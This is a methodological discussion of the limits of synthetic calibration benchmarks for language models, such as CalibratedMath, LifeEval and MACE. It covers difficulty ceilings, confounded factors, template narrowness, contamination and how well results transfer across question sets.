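A synthetic test is useful only for models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Generated questions tend to resemble one another, and all have answers that a program can check. These properties limit how far results from CalibratedMath, LifeEval and MACE apply elsewhere, though careful design can reduce some of these limits.

### Models that are too weak or too strong

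A model that is almost never right can get a good Brier score by always stating a confidence near 0. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 with GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and advised others to use models about as capable as the full GPT-3.

Strong models now score near the maximum on synthetic tests, which leaves little room to measure differences in calibration. A model that is right 98% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.02. Even if it could identify all its mistakes, its Brier score would improve by only 0.02. On a set of 1,000 questions, it would give about 20 wrong answers, too few to measure discrimination (how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) well.

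Whether a model reaches this limit in arithmetic depends heavily on whether it can write out its reasoning. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 questions per operation, using whole and decimal numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Each cell below gives accuracy with little or no reasoning, then with extensive reasoning.

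| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% → 98.4% | 14.2% → 97.8% | 6.6% → 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% → 91.0% | 20.6% → 42.2% | 21.8% → 48.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% → 92.4% | 20.2% → 63.6% | 16.4% → 54.0% |

GPT-5 used about 8,700 tokens per multiplication with extensive reasoning and 21 with minimal reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether commercial models complied, so they treat those models' results as upper bounds.

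These numbers are much longer than those in CalibratedMath's published examples, which have at most five digits. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones. Addition stays easy for longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 models on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro made very few errors when it could run code, and those came from not using the code or from copying its result incorrectly.

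A strong model that can reason or run code gets nearly every CalibratedMath question right, so the published benchmark tests very little of its calibration. Lin and colleagues expected other models to score higher on Multi-answer than on Add-subtract, as GPT-3 did, but a strong model has almost the same accuracy on both, which removes the benchmark's shift in base rate.

The suite is still useful for small models that answer directly. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which beat the larger Qwen3.5-2B (56.4%), so a model's size is a poor guide to whether a test suits it.

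A generator can produce harder questions for stronger models. Malek and colleagues found that o1 counted words almost perfectly in short paragraphs, but its accuracy fell below 40% when counting three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote a fixed set of 50 calculations by hand, which were easy for nearly all of the 15 models they tested, so this part of their test shows little about how the models differ.

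Longer numbers are obviously harder to add, so a model could lower its confidence based on length, without any ability to detect its own mistakes. Difficulty also depends on carries, which are less obvious than length. Bie and colleagues found that many addition errors occur next to columns whose digits sum to 9 or 10, where the model carries a 1 when it shouldn't or fails to carry one when it should. The errors largely fit the earlier formula for independent steps, with each such column treated as a step that can go wrong.

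If each such column causes a mistake 2% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, a sum with 5 of them has a 90% chance of being right and one with 20 has a 67% chance. A generator could vary the number of these columns while keeping the length constant. It could similarly vary the number of carries in multiplication, where Bolton and colleagues found lower accuracy on questions with more carries, even when the numbers were equally long. For example, 40 × 22 needs no carrying, while 99 × 55 needs it in three columns.

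Researchers can also make questions harder for a model by limiting its reasoning. If GPT-5 stated 97.8% confidence on Kreitner and colleagues' multiplications regardless of how much it reasoned, it would be calibrated with extensive reasoning but overconfident by 83.6 percentage points with minimal reasoning. Such a test would show whether confidence follows accuracy when the questions stay the same. But good calibration with one amount of reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration with another.

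*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that many calibration methods need training data on which the model's confidence varies, and there may be none if the model is confident about everything available. It proposes making a modified copy of the model uncertain and applying what is learned from the copy to the original.

### Several causes at once

GPT-3's confidence was too low on Multi-answer, possibly because of the number of correct answers, the new concepts or the higher base rate. All three change between Add-subtract and Multi-answer, so comparing the two can't separate their effects.

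Comparing sub-tasks within Multi-answer doesn't help much because there are only 16, and five of the six tasks have just two each. Generating more questions makes the accuracy estimate for each sub-task more precise but doesn't add sub-tasks. If sub-task accuracies have a standard deviation of 30 points, their mean estimates accuracy on multi-answer arithmetic in general with a standard error of 30/√16 = 7.5 points, however many questions each sub-task contains.

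A better design would vary the number of answers while keeping the concept and the base rate the same. One of the suite's own tasks suggests how. "Name a single multiple of 7 between 80 and 99" has three correct answers: 84, 91 and 98. Any m × d consecutive whole numbers contain exactly m multiples of d, so a random guess from that range is right with probability

m / (m × d) = 1/d

however many correct answers there are. For example, there is one multiple of 37 from 4,100 to 4,136, and there are four from 4,100 to 4,247. A random guess has a 2.7% chance of being right in both cases.

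A model will probably still do better when there are four multiples to find. The researcher would therefore use longer numbers for those questions, and test different lengths to find the ones at which the model is right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time for each number of answers. The table shows what to expect at 60% accuracy if the model spreads its correct answers evenly.

| Correct answers | Numbers in the range | Calibrated confidence | Share of samples giving each correct answer |
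|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 2d | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 4d | 60% | 15% |
| 6 | 6d | 60% | 10% |

A good method would give about 60% confidence in every row. Sampling agreement would probably fall, and a change in accuracy couldn't be the cause. The longer numbers could still be part of the cause, because accuracy depends on both length and answer count, so no design can vary answer count while keeping both length and accuracy fixed. The single-answer questions at 30%, 60% and 90% would show how confidence changes with length alone. With 1,000 questions in each of the 12 combinations, the standard error of each accuracy would be at most 1.6 points.

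MACE partly follows this design. Within each domain, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses a single template and changes only the condition. This keeps the concept and wording nearly constant, except in the rivers and languages domains, where questions with more correct answers can also be longer.

The base rate still varies, because a model's accuracy rises with the number of correct answers. To fix this, researchers would have to choose harder six-answer questions in advance. They can't discard the ones that the model got right, because selecting by outcome would make even a calibrated model look overconfident on the rest. Popularity might work as a guide, since MACE's construction already ranks subjects by Wikipedia page views. The six-answer questions could be about less popular awards, if a trial run confirmed that the model knows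 less about them.

### Narrow templates

These tests are narrow, as their creators acknowledge. Lin and colleagues suggested testing other subjects, such as history and biology, and other formats, such as chat, long answers and forecasts. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* calls LifeEval "idiosyncratic" and notes that the similarity of its questions makes them easy to compare but limits how far the results generalize. Wang, Ni and colleagues say that MACE gives up natural variety in phrasing and covers only short factual answers in English.

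Automatic filters for popularity and data quality removed 92.4% of the data collected for MACE before people checked the rest. This filtering made the answer key more reliable but excluded many obscure subjects, where a model is more likely to be wrong and accurate confidence estimates would be most useful.

Similar questions also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. LifeEval's 808 questions combine two sexes and four radii with a range of starting ages, which implies 101 ages. A model will probably give much the same answer about a man aged 30 as about a man aged 31. Treating all 808 answers as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty about how well the results apply to other kinds of prediction.

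Narrow templates make it easier to tell why confidence changes. When only the radius in a geometry question changes, a change in confidence must come from the radius, whereas two ordinary trivia questions differ in many ways at once. A generator can keep this advantage and add variety, for example by wording every subtraction problem in ten ways. Researchers should then hold some of the wordings out of training, because if they hold out only particular numbers, a model can do well by learning how often it succeeds on each template.

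### Questions the model may have seen

A test's questions or source data may have been in a model's training data. The LifeEval study checked for memorized life tables in two stages. A keyword search flagged 75.6% of the responses, many of which mentioned life expectancy only in general terms. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked for specific figures from the tables and found no evidence of them in 50.7% of all responses and only weak evidence in another 26.9%.

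The study argues that its analysis of overconfidence is still useful because access to the tables should raise both accuracy and confidence. This argument is only partly convincing. On most tests, a model that has memorized an answer must still judge whether it is right. A memorized life table, however, also contains the information needed to calculate the correct confidence, which is what LifeEval is meant to test. The check for use of the tables could also miss models that used them without showing it in their written reasoning.

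This problem is probably worse for ordinary questions because, as the study notes, answers to published sets such as SciQ are even more likely to have been in the training data. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided published material by writing all 200 of their questions by hand and keeping them private, but this means other researchers can't inspect them.

Randomly generated numbers protect against memorized answers only if there are enough combinations. A model could have seen many of the products of two-digit numbers in training, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs, but there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Even with enough combinations, a model may have been trained on problems built from the same template. Developers use generators such as REASONING GYM for reinforcement learning, and a model trained on one may be much better calibrated on its puzzles than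 on other tasks, even if every test puzzle is new.

Malek and colleagues tested for memorized solutions by changing the setting, but not the logic, of 64 of their simplified puzzles. The chameleons in one puzzle, for instance, became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the new versions, which suggests that the familiar wording had triggered the solution to the original, unsimplified puzzle. Researchers could test calibration the same way, by comparing a model's confidence on both versions.

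### Do the results carry over to other questions?

Lin and colleagues wanted calibrated models partly for claims that nobody can check yet, such as economic forecasts and answers to open problems in science. Calibration on these claims can't yet be measured, so anyone who relies on it has to assume that results from checkable questions carry over. It therefore matters whether those results carry over to other checkable questions.

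*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark of long answers with a fixed ground truth, and provides the most direct test of whether results on it carry over to other benchmarks. The study ranked methods of measuring confidence by their performance on SALT, on AIME (a mathematics competition) and on MMLU-Pro (which covers many subjects). The SALT ranking agreed substantially better with the AIME ranking than with the MMLU-Pro ranking. A method that does well on one benchmark may therefore not be the best choice for a very different one.

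The study also found that models that answered more accurately on SALT were better calibrated, but accuracy had no clear relation to how well a model's confidence ranked the right parts of an answer above the wrong ones. A test that measures only calibration error could therefore favor the most accurate model.

The MACE results allow a similar comparison. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested the same 15 methods with Llama-3.1-70B on MACE and on 500 questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. Ranking the methods by their published AUROC gives these rank correlations with Natural Questions:

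| MACE questions | Rank correlation with Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.79 |
| Mixture of one, two, four and six correct answers | 0.63 |

Sampling agreement came first or second in all three rankings, so a researcher who chose it because of MACE would also have done well on the search queries in Natural Questions. Other methods' ranks varied more. A measure based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities, corrected for length, came second on Natural Questions, eighth on single-answer MACE questions and twelfth on the mixture. Differences of a point or two on 500 questions could be due to chance, so the exact order near the top means little. MACE's questions are also about real facts, so this is an easier test of transfer than arithmetic questions would be.

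LifeEval reports calibration errors for 11 models on its own questions and on five existing question sets, which allows a comparison of model rankings instead of method rankings. The rank correlation between models' errors on LifeEval and on each of the other sets was 0.68 for LSAT-AR, 0.60 for HaluEval, 0.28 for BoolQ, 0.25 for SAT-EN and 0.22 for SciQ, an average of 0.41. With 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

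The five existing sets agree with each other even less than they agree with LifeEval, so this weak agreement may not be due to LifeEval's artificial task. The existing sets' ten pairwise correlations average 0.13, and BoolQ's correlation with SAT-EN is −0.63. These correlations are imprecise because the number of models is small and the errors for these sets are rounded to two decimals, which creates ties. Still, these results give no reason to think that LifeEval predicts calibration on a new set of questions worse than an ordinary set does.

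Much of the disagreement probably comes from how easy each set is. GPT-o3 had the second-lowest error on LifeEval but the highest on SciQ, where it answered 98% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 83%. Such caution increases calibration error on an easy test but reduces it on a hard one. A developer choosing a model for a particular use therefore has to measure its calibration on questions similar in kind and difficulty to those it will face.

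### Where generated questions do better

Generated questions let researchers change one property at a time, and they also make grading more reliable. If an answer key for natural questions wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, a perfectly calibrated model that is 95% confident will have a measured accuracy of about 90% and look 5 points overconfident. Checking a sum with a program avoids this error. To build MACE's answer key from real facts, Wang, Ni and colleagues needed ten annotators, who removed 19% of the subjects that had passed the automatic filters.

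Synthetic tests can also measure small effects, because the number of questions that can be generated is practically unlimited. The standard error of a model's accuracy can be as high as 7 points with 50 handwritten questions, but it is at most half a point with 10,000 generated ones. That is precise enough to detect a hard-easy effect of a few points at each level of difficulty.
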